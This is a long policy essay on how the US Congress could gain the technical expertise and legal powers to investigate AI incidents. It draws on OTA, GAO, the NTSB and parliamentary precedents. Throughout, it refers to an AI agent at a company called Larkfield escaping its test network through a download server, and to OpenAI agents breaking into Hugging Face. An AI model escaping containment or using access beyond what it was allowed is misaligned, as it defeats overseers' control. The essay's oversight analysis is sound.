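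In the report, OTA credited the program with "impressive technical achievements." It found that a first version might be ready between 1995 and 2000, on optimistic assumptions, and that it might destroy from a few to a modest fraction of the attacking warheads. It also found that the program's managers had not seriously studied what would happen if the Soviet Union had a comparable system in space. OTA worried about the software because nobody could test it realistically short of a nuclear war. The finding that reached the newspapers was that the system could "suffer a catastrophic failure" the first time anyone needed it (Los Angeles Times' *Panel Says ‘Star Wars’ Wouldn’t Work*).

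With this report, a senator could ask a Pentagon witness how the department proposed to test the software and whether it had studied a Soviet system in orbit, and would know beforehand what a good answer looked like. Supporters of permanent staff mostly want Congress to have the same ability with AI. OTA needed people who could tell which of the program's claims were supported by tests and which were only hopes, but they didn't have to be better engineers than the Pentagon's.

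OTA also needed access to information. Missile defense was a federal program, and the law required federal agencies to give OTA information on request. OTA's staff had high security clearances, and Carter spent three days at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory. Even so, OTA took until May 1988 to publish a version of the classified report it had delivered in August 1987, and the published version lacked three chapters that the Defense Department refused to clear. The comparison with AI is harder here, because the same law would not have required an AI company to give OTA access.

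### Why Congress closed it

Republicans won both chambers in the 1994 elections and promised to shrink government, beginning with Congress. In 1995 they stopped funding OTA. Representative Ron Packard, who managed the spending bill in the House, said OTA duplicated the work of other agencies and that CRS and GAO could take over whatever Congress needed. He also said, "I admit OTA has done a good job."

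Senator Daniel Inouye replied that GAO employed auditors and accountants rather than scientists, that CRS was already busy answering members' requests, and that both faced cuts of their own. GAO's later record weakens Packard's argument on this point. The agency didn't begin a pilot project in technology assessment until 2002 and published only 16 assessments between then and April 2020.

Critics had a stronger case when they said OTA was too slow. Robert Walker, a former Republican chairman of the House Science Committee, said that its reports too often arrived well after the decisions they were about. Defenders answered that OTA also gave briefings, testimony and short memos during long studies, and that many reports were still useful decades later. That lasting value is real, but it would have done little to help a committee that had to vote before the report was finished.

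Critics accused OTA of bias in the 1970s, saying that Senator Edward Kennedy dominated the office, and its missile defense studies revived the charge. Representative Rush Holt, a physicist, defended the office in 2016, saying it could see that the technology "wouldn't work as claimed, so they said so." Nobody has since built the shield Reagan described, which supports OTA's judgment. But a technical office can be right and still lose its budget if enough members think it belongs to the other side. Democrats controlled the House from OTA's founding until 1995, so many Republicans had little reason to regard the office as theirs.

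The cost of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) mattered more as a symbol than as a potential saving. Representative Amo Houghton, a Republican, proposed moving a smaller OTA into the Congressional Research Service, with 50 fewer jobs and about a third less money. Henry Hyde, another Republican, backed him, saying that Congress could save the money without losing the function, but the final bill closed the office.

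### Attempts to bring it back

Congress never repealed the law that created OTA, so it only needs to appoint a board and provide money to reopen the office. Members have long tried to get that money. In 2007 the senior Democrat and senior Republican on the House subcommittee that funds Congress both spoke of reviving OTA (Roll Call's *Lawmakers May Revive Technology Office* (2007)). In 2019 the House passed a bill with $6 million for the office, but the final law left the money out. Representative Mark Takano, the California Democrat who has pressed hardest for OTA's return, estimated around then that a restart would cost $2.5 million and full staffing another $35 million. The subcommittee's chairman, Tim Ryan, warned him that finding the money would be "a battle royale," Herman reported on Countable.

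In May 2025, 34 House Democrats asked for $6 million again, and late that year Takano's office said it was preparing another bill (Capitol Hill Citizen (2025)). No Republican signed the 2025 request, although the office would need support from both parties. Senator Van Hollen's AI plan of November 2026 also calls for OTA's return, and he may soon be in a better position than Takano to get it.

Others would rather build on what exists. In July 2026 the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which advises Congress, drafted two bills. The *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* would write GAO's science team into law, making it harder to abolish. The *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* would create an Office of the Congressional Science and Technology Advisor. The idea for the office dates from a 2019 study by the National Academy of Public Administration, which wanted it to help committees recruit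 technical advisers and make better use of the advice they already receive. When the commission published the drafts, it was still inviting members of Congress to sponsor them.

### What GAO's science team and CRS do now

GAO set up its Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team (STAA) in 2019 with 49 people. According to the Brennan Center, it had 157 by August 2023, more than OTA's permanent staff in the mid-1980s. The team may be smaller today, because GAO's funding from Congress stayed at about $812 million in fiscal 2026 and rising costs have forced the agency to shrink. In *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*, Brown (2026), GAO's acting head, asked for $860 million and said that even this would leave GAO with about a tenth fewer staff than at the end of fiscal 2024. Permanent staff can also be lost quickly if Congress cuts funding. In 2025 a House committee proposed cutting GAO's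 funding by 49 percent, but the cut failed. GAO's head at the time had warned that the agency would have to "stop all technical assistance" to Congress (Center for Study of Responsive Law's *Cuts to GAO, Library of Congress underscore the need*).

STAA writes technology assessments, two-page summaries for members, and guides to estimating the cost of big engineering projects. It also audits federal science programs. Brown's list of assessments since 2019 has 44 titles, some of them unfinished. Eight are about AI, including three on generative AI: how companies develop it commercially, how they train it, and how it affects people and the environment. These are good subjects for a committee writing a law, but none of the eight titles concerns a particular company's conduct.

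The team has less freedom than OTA had. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Returning Science and Technology Assessment to Congress* points out that the team has no budget line or hiring authority of its own and works inside an auditing agency with a cautious culture. Kosar calls the team "better than nothing."

The Congressional Research Service (CRS) answers questions from members and committees, often in confidence. It had 609 employees and a budget of roughly $107 million in 2015, and its appropriation for fiscal 2024 was about $136 million. A CRS analyst can explain to a committee what a firewall does, the law on computer intrusion, and which questions earlier hearings left unanswered. CRS used to lend its specialists to committees for months at a time, which would suit an AI inquiry well. It no longer does so, though House appropriators have considered reviving the practice.

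GAO has some of the technical skill that fact-finding requires. Besides its engineers and analysts, it has had a laboratory that tests the security of computer networks. People who have spent years looking for open routes out of federal agencies' systems would find Larkfield's settings file familiar, but their experience is with systems that belong to the government.

### How far GAO can go into a private company

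Under the U.S. Code, GAO's main task is to evaluate government programs and activities. Federal agencies must give it the information it needs for this, and it can sue them if they refuse. Agencies sometimes resist anyway. In 2025 GAO's top lawyer told staff about "some outright denials," according to NOTUS's *The Trump Administration Keeps Ghosting Its Congressional Watchdog*. Some agencies objected that a request had come from a ranking member rather than a chair.

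The rule is narrower for private companies. The U.S. Code's *Availability of information and inspection of records* lets the head of GAO subpoena a record from someone outside the government only if GAO already has a right of access to it "by law or by agreement." Many federal contracts grant that right for records that concern the work. If Larkfield had sold its agent to the Pentagon, GAO could probably look at how Larkfield billed for it and whether it met the terms. But that right would not cover the logs of an internal test unrelated to the contract, so GAO would have to request them and Larkfield could refuse.

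CRS has even less power. It can request records from federal departments and agencies when a committee authorizes it to act as the committee's agent, but the law has no similar provision for companies.

Congress has widened GAO's access before. After the oil crisis of the early 1970s, it wanted to check what energy companies were telling the government. A 1975 law, *Powers and duties of Comptroller General* in the U.S. Code, let GAO's head subpoena witnesses and documents for that purpose and demand sworn written answers from "any person." During the pandemic, Congress let GAO inspect the facilities of private companies that received federal aid and interview their staff. A similar law for AI companies could be short, but it would have to say which companies it covers and protect their trade secrets. Unlike a select committee, it would also need the president's signature or enough votes to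 override a veto.

OTA's old law goes further than GAO's. It lets a majority of the board subpoena witnesses and documents, even if no other law gives OTA access to them. The board is evenly divided between the parties, so a majority requires at least one vote from each if every member attends. On paper, a revived OTA could have demanded Larkfield's logs. But the same law forbids OTA to operate laboratories or test facilities, so it would have had to hire someone else to rebuild the test network. Those who want OTA back for AI should probably ask Congress to change that provision.

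Until Congress changes one of these laws, permanent staff would have to work through a committee. The committee would issue the subpoena, and GAO or CRS staff would help write it and review the response. The second view therefore looks more like a condition on the first than an alternative to it.

### Germany and the United Kingdom

Other parliaments kept their technical offices. Germany's parliament, the Bundestag, has had one, known as TAB, since 1990. A research institute in Karlsruhe runs it under contract, and the Bundestag committee responsible for research decides what it studies. According to Transformer, Germany was among the first countries to have a parliamentary study of generative AI, six months after ChatGPT launched. This partly answers the complaint that such offices are always late.

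The Bundestag also creates inquiry commissions, in which outside experts serve alongside members of parliament and vote on the findings. The one on AI, which worked from 2018 to 2020, had 19 members of parliament and 19 experts. Because the experts take part throughout, they can correct a member's misunderstanding before the report is final. But the parties nominate the experts, so the experts reflect the political balance in parliament, and the commission can't force anyone to testify or hand over documents.

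That power belongs to a different body, the committee of inquiry, whose members are all politicians. Such a committee can appoint an outside investigator to examine the evidence. When the payments company Wirecard collapsed in 2020 after reporting €1.9 billion that did not exist, the Bundestag's committee of inquiry appointed an auditor, Martin Wambach. His team examined the working papers of Wirecard's auditor, EY, and severely criticized EY's work. So although Germany has a permanent technical office, it relied on an outside expert with access to the evidence to find out what a company had done.

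Britain has had a Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology since 1989. It is small and best known for four-page briefings that explain a subject to members of both houses. For inquiries, select committees appoint specialist advisers, usually academics, who work part-time for a daily fee. An adviser suggests witnesses, drafts questions and tells the committee's staff when an answer makes no sense. Unlike American select committees, British ones are mostly permanent, so an adviser joins a staff that already knows how to run an inquiry.

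The best test of this system against a technology company is the House of Commons inquiry into disinformation, which the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee ran between 2017 and 2019 under Damian Collins, a Conservative. The committee had a specialist adviser, Charles Kriel, and heard 73 witnesses. Much of the inquiry concerned Facebook and how outsiders had obtained its users' data. Mark Zuckerberg declined to appear, and Facebook instead sent its chief technology officer, Mike Schroepfer, in April 2018. The committee complained afterward that he had failed to answer fully on about 40 points.

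The committee had more success with Ted Kramer, the head of a small software company that was suing Facebook in California. In November 2018 Kramer was visiting London with internal Facebook documents from the lawsuit on his computer. The House of Commons sent an official to his hotel, and Kramer handed them over under threat of punishment. The documents included emails about how Facebook had traded access to users' data for favors from other companies, and Collins published about 250 pages of them.

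A genuine technical record can mislead a committee. At a hearing that month, Collins said a Facebook engineer had warned in 2014 that Russian internet addresses were pulling more than three billion data points a day through an access key belonging to Pinterest, another social media company. It sounded like a huge Russian data theft that Facebook had hidden. Facebook replied that the same engineers had looked into it further and found no evidence of specific Russian activity. The email was genuine, but it was an early warning of the kind engineers send before they know what is happening. An engineer on the committee's staff would probably have asked what the follow-up investigation found before anyone read the warning aloud. That engineer would still have needed Facebook's access logs to check the company's answer, and the committee didn't have them.

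The inquiry handled emails about business decisions well, as the House antitrust subcommittee did a year or two later. It had a permanent technical office nearby and its own adviser, but it couldn't settle a question about traffic on Facebook's servers.

### Congress could have hired them already

Permanent technical staff would be cheap by federal standards. OTA's last budget would be about $45 million in today's money, and Graves thinks a modern equivalent would cost closer to $100 million a year. Congress sets its own budget and the size of its support agencies, so it could reopen OTA without agreement from the companies or the courts. It has declined to do so for 31 years, under both parties.

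Kosar says few politicians want to argue for more staff because voters think Congress already has too many. Michael McCord, who served on the panel behind the 2019 National Academy of Public Administration study, was more pessimistic. His panel didn't recommend reviving OTA, partly because Congress had "consistently" chosen not to, and he doubted that support for a new office would last. His doubt seems reasonable, because an office that tells members which experts to believe will eventually tell powerful members that theirs are wrong. The attempt to halve GAO's budget in 2025 also suggests he had a point.

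The objection is strongest against the claim that permanent staff must come first. If Congress had to hire its own engineers before investigating AI companies, members who opposed an investigation could block it by refusing to hire any. Hiring also takes time, even when the money is there. GAO took four years to expand its science team from 49 people to 157, so a committee that waited for a similar expansion beginning in January 2027 would start work in about 2031.

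## The view that technical fact-finding should be done outside Congress

Members of the House face voters every two years and usually question witnesses for five minutes at a time. They also tend to know which answer would help their side before anyone reads the logs. In the Larkfield case, members who want limits on AI testing would hope for an unknown flaw, while those who want to leave the industry alone would hope that somebody had left the server open. This can distort an inquiry even if nobody lies, because a chair can stop looking once the staff find some support for the answer the chair prefers.

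People who hold the third view want specialists with no stake in the answer to establish the facts, with Congress overseeing them. These specialists would also get more practice. A committee might investigate one AI break-in in ten years, while someone who has investigated thirty knows which records companies forget to save. Congress already divides the work this way in aviation. After a plane crash, accident investigators collect the wreckage, and committee lawyers wait for their findings before arguing about the law.

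For AI, the work could go to a temporary commission, a permanent accident investigator, or evaluators and auditors inside the companies. The table gives two examples of each.

| Body | Who appoints it | What it can compel | How long it takes | Whom it answers to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9/11 Commission (2002–2004) | The president chose the chair; leaders of both parties in Congress chose the other nine members | Witnesses and documents, if the chair and vice chair agreed or six members voted for it | 20 months from the law to the report | Congress and the president |
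| Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2009–2011) | Democratic leaders in Congress chose six members, Republican leaders four | Witnesses and documents, if the chair and vice chair agreed or a majority with at least one Republican appointee voted for it | 20 months from the law to the report | Congress and the president |
| National Transportation Safety Board | The president nominates five members and the Senate confirms them | Witnesses, records and physical evidence | Often one to two years | Nobody directs its findings; Congress funds it |
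| Cyber Safety Review Board (2022–2025) | Homeland security officials | Nothing | Under eight months for its last report | The homeland security secretary and the president |
| Evaluators under the draft SAFE AI Act | The federal government | Tests of a model before the company uses or releases it | Most of the act would start after 18 months | The Commerce Department |
| Auditors under the White House accord | The company | Nothing | No date for finishing | The company |

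### Commissions

In October, Zoë Baird's *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (2026) called on Congress to set up a bipartisan commission on AI and give it six months to produce a first report. Baird, who advised the commerce secretary in the Biden administration, wants the members to include leaders of the relevant committees, former officials, independent experts and people from the AI companies. She does not say who would appoint them or whether they could issue subpoenas. Her questions for the commission, all of which the members could answer without reading any logs, are about the government's role, the duties of AI developers, the sharing of information, and agreements with other countries, especially China.

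The six-month timetable probably suits questions like Baird's. She used to run the Markle Foundation, which convened a private task force after the attacks of September 11, 2001. She recalls that the task force needed six months to write a plan for intelligence agencies to share information. The 9/11 Commission, which also had to establish what had happened, took more than three times as long.

People usually cite that commission as the success, and it did settle at least one technical dispute. In May 2003 it heard testimony that air traffic controllers had told the military about the hijacking of United Airlines Flight 93 at 9:16 a.m., well before the plane crashed in Pennsylvania. The commission's staff then discovered that they had not received all the relevant tapes and records, so the commission subpoenaed the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control, and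 later the Defense Department. When the staff compared the tapes with radar data, they found that the hijackers had not attacked until 9:28. The military's regional air defense center first heard about the flight at 10:07, four minutes after the crash.

A committee checking Larkfield's claim that its system "was isolated" would similarly have to compare an official account with timestamped records. But the 9/11 Commission mostly needed government records, and victims' families kept pressing the White House to release them. All ten members signed the report in July 2004, and Congress reorganized the intelligence agencies that December.

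Congress tried a similar design after the 2008 financial crisis, with a much worse result. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission interviewed more than 700 people and held 19 days of hearings. In January 2011 its six Democratic appointees issued the report over the objections of all four Republican ones. Three of the Republicans wrote a joint dissent, and the fourth, Peter Wallison, wrote his own, which blamed government housing policy. All ten had access to the same evidence, and they disagreed mostly about why the crisis had happened. The members of an AI commission might likewise agree that an agent got out through a download server and still publish three explanations of why it happened.

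Outside commissions might also publish too late. President Obama signed the Dodd-Frank financial reform law six months before the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported. Senator Levin's subcommittee, working inside Congress, produced a bipartisan report on the same crisis. An inquiry outside Congress can evidently still be partisan, at least when party leaders choose its members. The 9/11 Commission's even split, with five members from each party, may have helped it as much as its members' expertise, because neither side could outvote the other and publish alone.

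### The accident investigator

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is a better model for finding out what happened in a single incident. Congress has made it responsible for investigating every civil aviation accident in the United States, and significant accidents on railroads, highways, ships and pipelines, according to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*. The board determines the probable cause and recommends changes, but it can't fine anyone or force anyone to make those changes. Federal law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages, which gives companies less reason to fear helping it.

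The NTSB spends the vast majority of its money on its workforce, according to its *FY2027 Budget Submission*, but it still can't employ an expert on every aircraft. So it makes the manufacturer a party to the investigation. The FAA is always a party too, and the airline and the pilots' union usually are. Each party lends technical staff to small groups led by NTSB investigators. One group might examine the engines and another the flight recorders. The manufacturer's engineers know where to find the right drawing and what an odd reading means. They help gather the facts and may send the board their own proposed findings, but they don't write the board's analysis or vote on the cause. The NTSB doesn't let lawyers or insurers represent a party.

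In the Larkfield case, one of the company's network engineers would explain the format of the logs to a government investigator. An engineer from the firm whose server the agent entered would also be there, with that firm's record of the connection. Each engineer would have a reason to object if the other left something out. The method would work less well if the agent had damaged only Larkfield's systems, because then everyone present who understood the agent well might work for Larkfield.

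In 1999, RAND Corporation researchers reviewing the NTSB's methods at its request warned that parties expecting lawsuits had a motive to steer an investigation, and urged the agency to find more independent experts. The NTSB has some control over the parties. In 2018 it removed Tesla from its investigation of a fatal crash after the company publicly discussed the causes before the board had finished, though it could still subpoena Tesla's records.

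Companies that remain part of an investigation can be slow to help. In January 2024 a panel blew out of the side of a Boeing 737 in flight. Two months later the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, told a Senate committee that Boeing still had not given her investigators the names of everyone on the team that handled the doors. Boeing supplied the full list that day. The NTSB could have subpoenaed the names, but embarrassing Boeing at a Senate hearing was quicker.

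Aviation investigators also have better evidence. Federal rules require airliners to carry flight recorders, which are built to survive a crash. No federal law makes an AI company keep a comparable record of what its agents do in internal tests. Without such a law, an AI accident board would have only the records the company happened to save.

The NTSB's independence from the rest of the government may be its most useful feature, because it lets the board report failures that an agency such as the FAA would be unlikely to report about itself. In January 2025 an American Airlines jet and an Army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. The NTSB (2026) told Congress that it finished its report in about a year, with 74 findings and 50 recommendations. Shepardson (2026) reported in *US Senate committee to hold hearing with NTSB chair* that investigators found systemic failures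 at the FAA.

### What became of the Cyber Safety Review Board

The federal government has already tried to copy this model for computer break-ins. The Cyber Safety Review Board began in February 2022, after an executive order by President Biden. Barnabi's *Lawmakers urge DHS to reestablish Cyber Safety Review Board disbanded by Trump* describes the NTSB as the board's model. The board brought together officials and private experts, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) managed and funded it, MeriTalk reported. Unlike the NTSB, it had no subpoena power and relied on companies to cooperate.

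The board's last report shows what experts can achieve without legal powers. In 2023 hackers linked to China read senior American officials' email using a stolen Microsoft signing key, a secret code that let them pass as legitimate users. That September Microsoft published a blog post with a likely explanation of how the hackers had obtained the key. When the board asked about the evidence, Microsoft admitted in November that the post was inaccurate, but it didn't correct it publicly until March 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked when it would. The board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the break-in, but never learned how the hackers got the key, because Microsoft didn't know either. Still, a group of volunteers got Microsoft to withdraw a wrong technical explanation, which is a better result than many committees have achieved with subpoenas.

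In January 2025, at the start of President Trump's second term, the Department of Homeland Security ended all memberships of its advisory committees, including those of the Cyber Safety Review Board. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the board was then investigating how a Chinese group known as Salt Typhoon had hacked nine American telecommunications companies. In May, senators wrote to the department asking it to re-establish the board (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2025). The department does not seem to have done so.

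An executive order led to the board's creation, so the executive branch could end its work without asking Congress. The NTSB is established by statute, which protects it better but not completely. In May 2025 Trump removed its vice chair, Alvin Brown, a Democrat whose term had more than a year to run. An AI accident board that blamed a company close to the White House, or the White House's own AI policy, could expect similar interference.

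Bills in Congress have so far focused on making companies report AI incidents. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act, which would require companies to notify the Commerce Department of certain dangerous incidents within seven days of discovering them. In the most serious cases, the department would have to tell Congress within 48 hours, according to PYMNTS, a business news site. Congress would then learn of a break-in quickly, but would rely largely on the company's own account.

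A proper AI accident board would take years to build. When Congress set up the NTSB in 1967, it took over experienced crash investigators from the Civil Aeronautics Board, but it remained attached to the Transportation Department until 1975. Few people have reconstructed what an AI agent did in a real incident, and many of them work for AI companies or for small outside groups such as METR, which investigated the Hugging Face breach.

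### Evaluators and auditors inside the companies

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer want the government to have people inside AI companies before anything goes wrong. Their bill, the SAFE AI Act, is still a discussion draft, sponsored by two Democrats and one Republican. "No industry gets to police itself," Jacobs said in her office's announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

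Under the draft SAFE AI Act, government evaluators embedded in AI companies would test models before the companies released them or used them internally. The commerce secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare the bill with the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, which would leave the testing to independent verification organizations. They consider it the strongest of the three but worry about the 18 months before most of it would take effect.

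Embedded evaluators could examine an incident sooner than a congressional committee can, and with prior knowledge of the company's systems. If Larkfield's agent broke out on a Tuesday night, they could check the network settings the next morning, and they would already know what the settings should be. A committee chair's letter might arrive three weeks later, after the company had deleted some of the logs.

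But the same evaluators may have approved the agent or the test the week before, in which case they would be investigating their own judgment. Congress separated the NTSB from the Transportation Department partly because crash investigators often have to examine what the department's regulators did. Evaluators under the Commerce Department would have the same problem. The natural remedy is a separate investigator for serious incidents, who could interview the evaluators as witnesses.

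An agency can also ignore what its own inspectors find. From 2004 to 2008, examiners from the Office of Thrift Supervision, a federal bank regulator, identified more than 500 serious deficiencies at Washington Mutual, a large mortgage lender. The agency, which got 12 to 15 percent of its revenue from the bank's fees, did little to force the bank to fix its lending, and the bank failed in September 2008. Even with specialist examiners in place, Congress had to investigate, and the public knows most of this because Levin's subcommittee obtained the agency's records.

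The outside auditors who may arrive first have much weaker legal backing. On September 29, 2026, six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies have since agreed to hire external auditors by December 31, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By the end of January, the companies are also supposed to have minimum standards for their technical safety controls and to "aim" to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance.

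A good auditor could still learn a lot, and a company with nothing to hide might welcome one. Problems arise when the auditor wants to see something the company would rather not show. About two weeks before the accord, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and more than a dozen other organizations wrote to the Senate's leaders. They complained that companies' existing voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to," and asked Congress to make independent audits mandatory. The White House has considered turning the accord into binding regulation, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

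Making audits mandatory would not settle who pays for them. Anthropic has privately offered members of Congress a draft bill under which evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine AI companies. The companies could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that AI safety advocates attacked the draft for making a dangerous model harder to stop, and that Anthropic promised to revise it.

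The condition on payment is sensible, but it doesn't address the auditor's desire to be hired again next year. EY, for example, approved Wirecard's accounts for years while Wirecard was paying it. The pressure could be worse in AI, where an auditor may have only half a dozen possible clients, any of which could hire away the auditor's best employees.

For now, government evaluators look like a better choice than private ones. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that the government must start the work because no independent private market for it exists yet. Discussing a plan from OpenAI, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly argues that, with roughly five leading companies to cover, government assessors could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from scratch.

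The institute also found a weakness in OpenAI's plan, which would require a government evaluation before each release but let a company release the model anyway if the evaluators missed their deadline. As with OTA, a hostile majority in Congress could therefore use funding rather than repeal to make a strict law ineffective, in this case by paying for too few evaluators.

### What Congress would still have to judge

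The NTSB's report on the Washington collision is about as good as outside fact-finding gets, and Congress still had trouble using it. The Senate Commerce Committee questioned NTSB Chair Homendy on February 12, 2026, within weeks of the board's findings, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Chair Testifies Before Senate Commerce Committee on DCA Crash Investigation*. Members then split over two bills, a Senate bill that fell one vote short in the House and a package from House leaders. Homendy said it was misleading to claim that the House package would address her agency's recommendations. Transport Topics reported in *NTSB's Homendy* that she called the package's requirements "watered-down."

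Hardly anyone in that argument disputed what had happened over the river. Part of the disagreement was over whether the law should require ADS-B In, equipment that shows pilots where nearby aircraft are, or allow alternatives. To vote intelligently, a member had to know whether the alternatives would have warned the two crews in time. By late March the House committees had accepted technical help from the NTSB in revising their bill. That was sensible, but it meant relying on the investigators to explain what followed from their own report. In July, six months after the board adopted the report, Homendy said the country was "no closer" to fixing many of the problems, according to WTOP's *NTSB chair pleads for urgency from Congress* (2026).

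Congress would find reports on AI incidents harder to use than reports on plane crashes. It has been reading crash reports for decades, and most members have some idea of what an air traffic controller does. Few could say whether an AI system's escape is more worrying if it was caused by a firewall rule or by a flaw in a download server, or what law would prevent either. If outside investigators disagreed, as the members of the financial crisis commission did, Congress would have as much trouble deciding between them as a chief counsel whose two engineers read the logs differently.

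Congress also has to be able to tell when its specialists are no longer doing their job. The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act would have GAO report every year on whether the auditors remain independent of the AI companies, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the online forum LessWrong. GAO's accountants can trace who pays whom, but judging the audits takes technical knowledge. If an auditor reports that an agent could not get out of its test network, someone who works for Congress has to be able to ask how many times the auditor tried, with what tools, and whether the company had mentioned the download server.

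## How much technical expertise Congress has, and how independent it is

Nobody publishes a count of the people working for Congress who could put those questions to an auditor and judge the answers. Published staffing figures cover employees of every kind. They show that House committees lost about a third of their staff in 1995 and never returned to their earlier staffing level.

*House of Representatives Staff Levels, 1977-2023* (Petersen, 2023) counts staff from telephone directories, because the House keeps no official tally by office. It found 2,233 committee staff in 1992, 1,947 in 1994 and 1,258 in 1995. By 2023, the last year counted, there were 1,170, the lowest number in the series. Newt Gingrich, the Republican who became Speaker in 1995, had promised to cut committee staff by a third. His majority also cut staff at GAO and CRS by more than 20 percent, according to *CRS, AI, and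 Congress's Information Problem* in First Branch Forecast, a newsletter about Congress.

Some of the 1995 drop in committee staff may reflect jobs being reclassified rather than cut. The number of people working for House officers, such as the chief administrator, rose by about 300 that year, and some of them took over work that a committee used to oversee. But committees lost nearly 700 staff, so most of the drop looks real. Wolanin's *Senate Staff Levels, 1977-2022* describes a similar shift of Senate staff from committees to senators' personal offices. A House member has about 15 personal staff, only about eight of whom work in Washington.

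Saksa reported in Roll Call in 2024 that conservative and liberal experts testifying at a House hearing had all asked for more congressional staff.

Evidence on technical training is thinner and older. About ten years ago Travis Moore, who founded the fellowship program TechCongress, said he had found seven people with formal technical training among some 3,500 legislative staff. In 2017 the Congressional Management Foundation, a nonprofit that advises members' offices, surveyed senior staff about expert advice. Four in five called access to good nonpartisan expertise inside Congress very important, and about a quarter were very satisfied with what they had. Both results predate ChatGPT and GAO's science team, so they describe an earlier Congress. Newer surveys are scarce, partly because offices discourage staff from answering them, as First Branch Forecast points out.

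### Pay, turnover and empty posts

Until 2021, House aides could not earn more than the members they worked for. The Speaker then removed that limit and in 2022 set the maximum staff salary at $203,700, which has since gone up. Few aides earn close to the maximum. A legislative assistant, who handles policy questions in a member's office, typically earns well under $100,000 and tends to leave within a couple of years. By comparison, Anthropic advertised research engineering jobs in 2025 at $315,000 and up, before stock.

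Congress will never match what AI companies pay, but it may not have to. Many engineers who can read a firewall's settings work elsewhere, such as at hospitals or state governments, on ordinary salaries. The pay gap matters most for the few questions that need someone who has trained large models.

Turnover is probably the bigger obstacle. LegiStorm, a company that tracks congressional staff, found that House turnover in 2021 was the highest in at least two decades. Staffing also changes when a new party takes control of a chamber. The House Energy and Commerce Committee listed 103 people in 2018, 58 in the spring of 2019, just after Democrats took the House, and 93 a year later. Other committees grew over the same period, so the dip may be a quirk of the directory. It may also mean that the new chair was still hiring in April, which would be a difficult time to begin a major AI investigation.

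A lack of money, rather than trouble recruiting, seems to limit the size of CRS's staff. The Library of Congress' *Fiscal 2027 Budget Justification* (2026) lists 641 funded posts for CRS in fiscal 2025, of which it used 591. CRS spent all but about $200,000 of its $136.1 million budget that year, so it could not have paid another fifty people. Its 2026 budget was exactly the same. For 2027, CRS asked for $1.6 million toward AI work, including five new posts, but the same request would move five other posts to the Law Library, so CRS would not grow.

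### How borrowed experts get there

Congress fills some of the gap with people whom somebody else pays, and each arrangement has its own terms.

| Route | How many | How long | Who pays | Who directs the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TechCongress | 15 in 2026 | 10 or 12 months | TechCongress, from donations | Senior staff in the host office |
| Horizon Fellowship | Varies, and federal agencies take some | Usually a year, sometimes two | Horizon, from philanthropy | The host office |
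| Science society fellowships | About 30 a year | About a year, from September | The scientific society | The host office |
| Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) program | Groups of existing staff | Alongside their jobs | FAI pays for the training | Their usual employer |
| Agency staff on loan | Whatever the agency agrees to | Up to a year for GAO staff | The agency, often with repayment | The committee |
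| Consultants | Whatever the budget allows | The length of the contract | The committee | The committee |

Science societies have placed fellows in Congress the longest. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) sent its first seven in 1973, and societies of physicists, chemists and engineers now sponsor their own. They choose people with doctorates or long experience, but an expert in polymers may know nothing about network logs.

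TechCongress is closer to what an AI inquiry needs. According to TechCongress' *Where They're Serving*, the 2026 fellows' specialties range from data science and defense technology to climate, and they advise on subjects including AI and cybersecurity. The program placed 14 people the year before and hoped to place 20 this time (TechCongress (2025)). Early-career fellows need two to six years' experience and receive the equivalent of $73,500 a year, while mid-career fellows receive about $96,700, according to TechCongress' *Apply to Our Fellowship Programs*. Fellows' duties can include preparing committee investigations.

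These fellows report to a chief of staff or a staff director (TechCongress, *The Senior Congressional Innovation Fellowship*). These supervisors can judge a memo well, but they are unlikely to notice if its author has misread a log. A fellow three years out of graduate school could tell a committee that Larkfield's network was sealed, and nobody in the room would know enough to check the claim, as a more senior engineer would at a company.

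The fellowships also end at a bad time. The early-career fellows finished in October 2026, and the mid-career fellows finish in December, with an optional extra month for writing and job-hunting. Most of the fellows who were on Capitol Hill when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face will therefore have left by the time the new majority arrives on January 3. Some offices hire their fellows, but in the others a new person starts from the beginning.

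FAI instead trains people who already have jobs in Congress or the administration. Samuel Hammond, who directs FAI's AI policy work, told Transformer that the shortage of technical talent is worst on the right, and that staff come to him because their boss "wants to do something on AI" and has given them no other direction. FAI runs the Conservative AI Policy Fellowship for mid-career staff and co-sponsors a second program that takes more senior people to San Francisco to hear from AI companies. A staffer with this training might well know to ask for the settings file, but would still need someone else to interpret it.

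Committees can hire senior consultants, but the 1970 law that allows this limits their pay. An individual on a daily rate can't earn more per day than the committee's best-paid employee could. Under the 2022 pay ceiling, the limit was roughly $800 a day, which is modest for a specialist in computer break-ins. A committee with the budget can avoid this limit by contracting with a firm.

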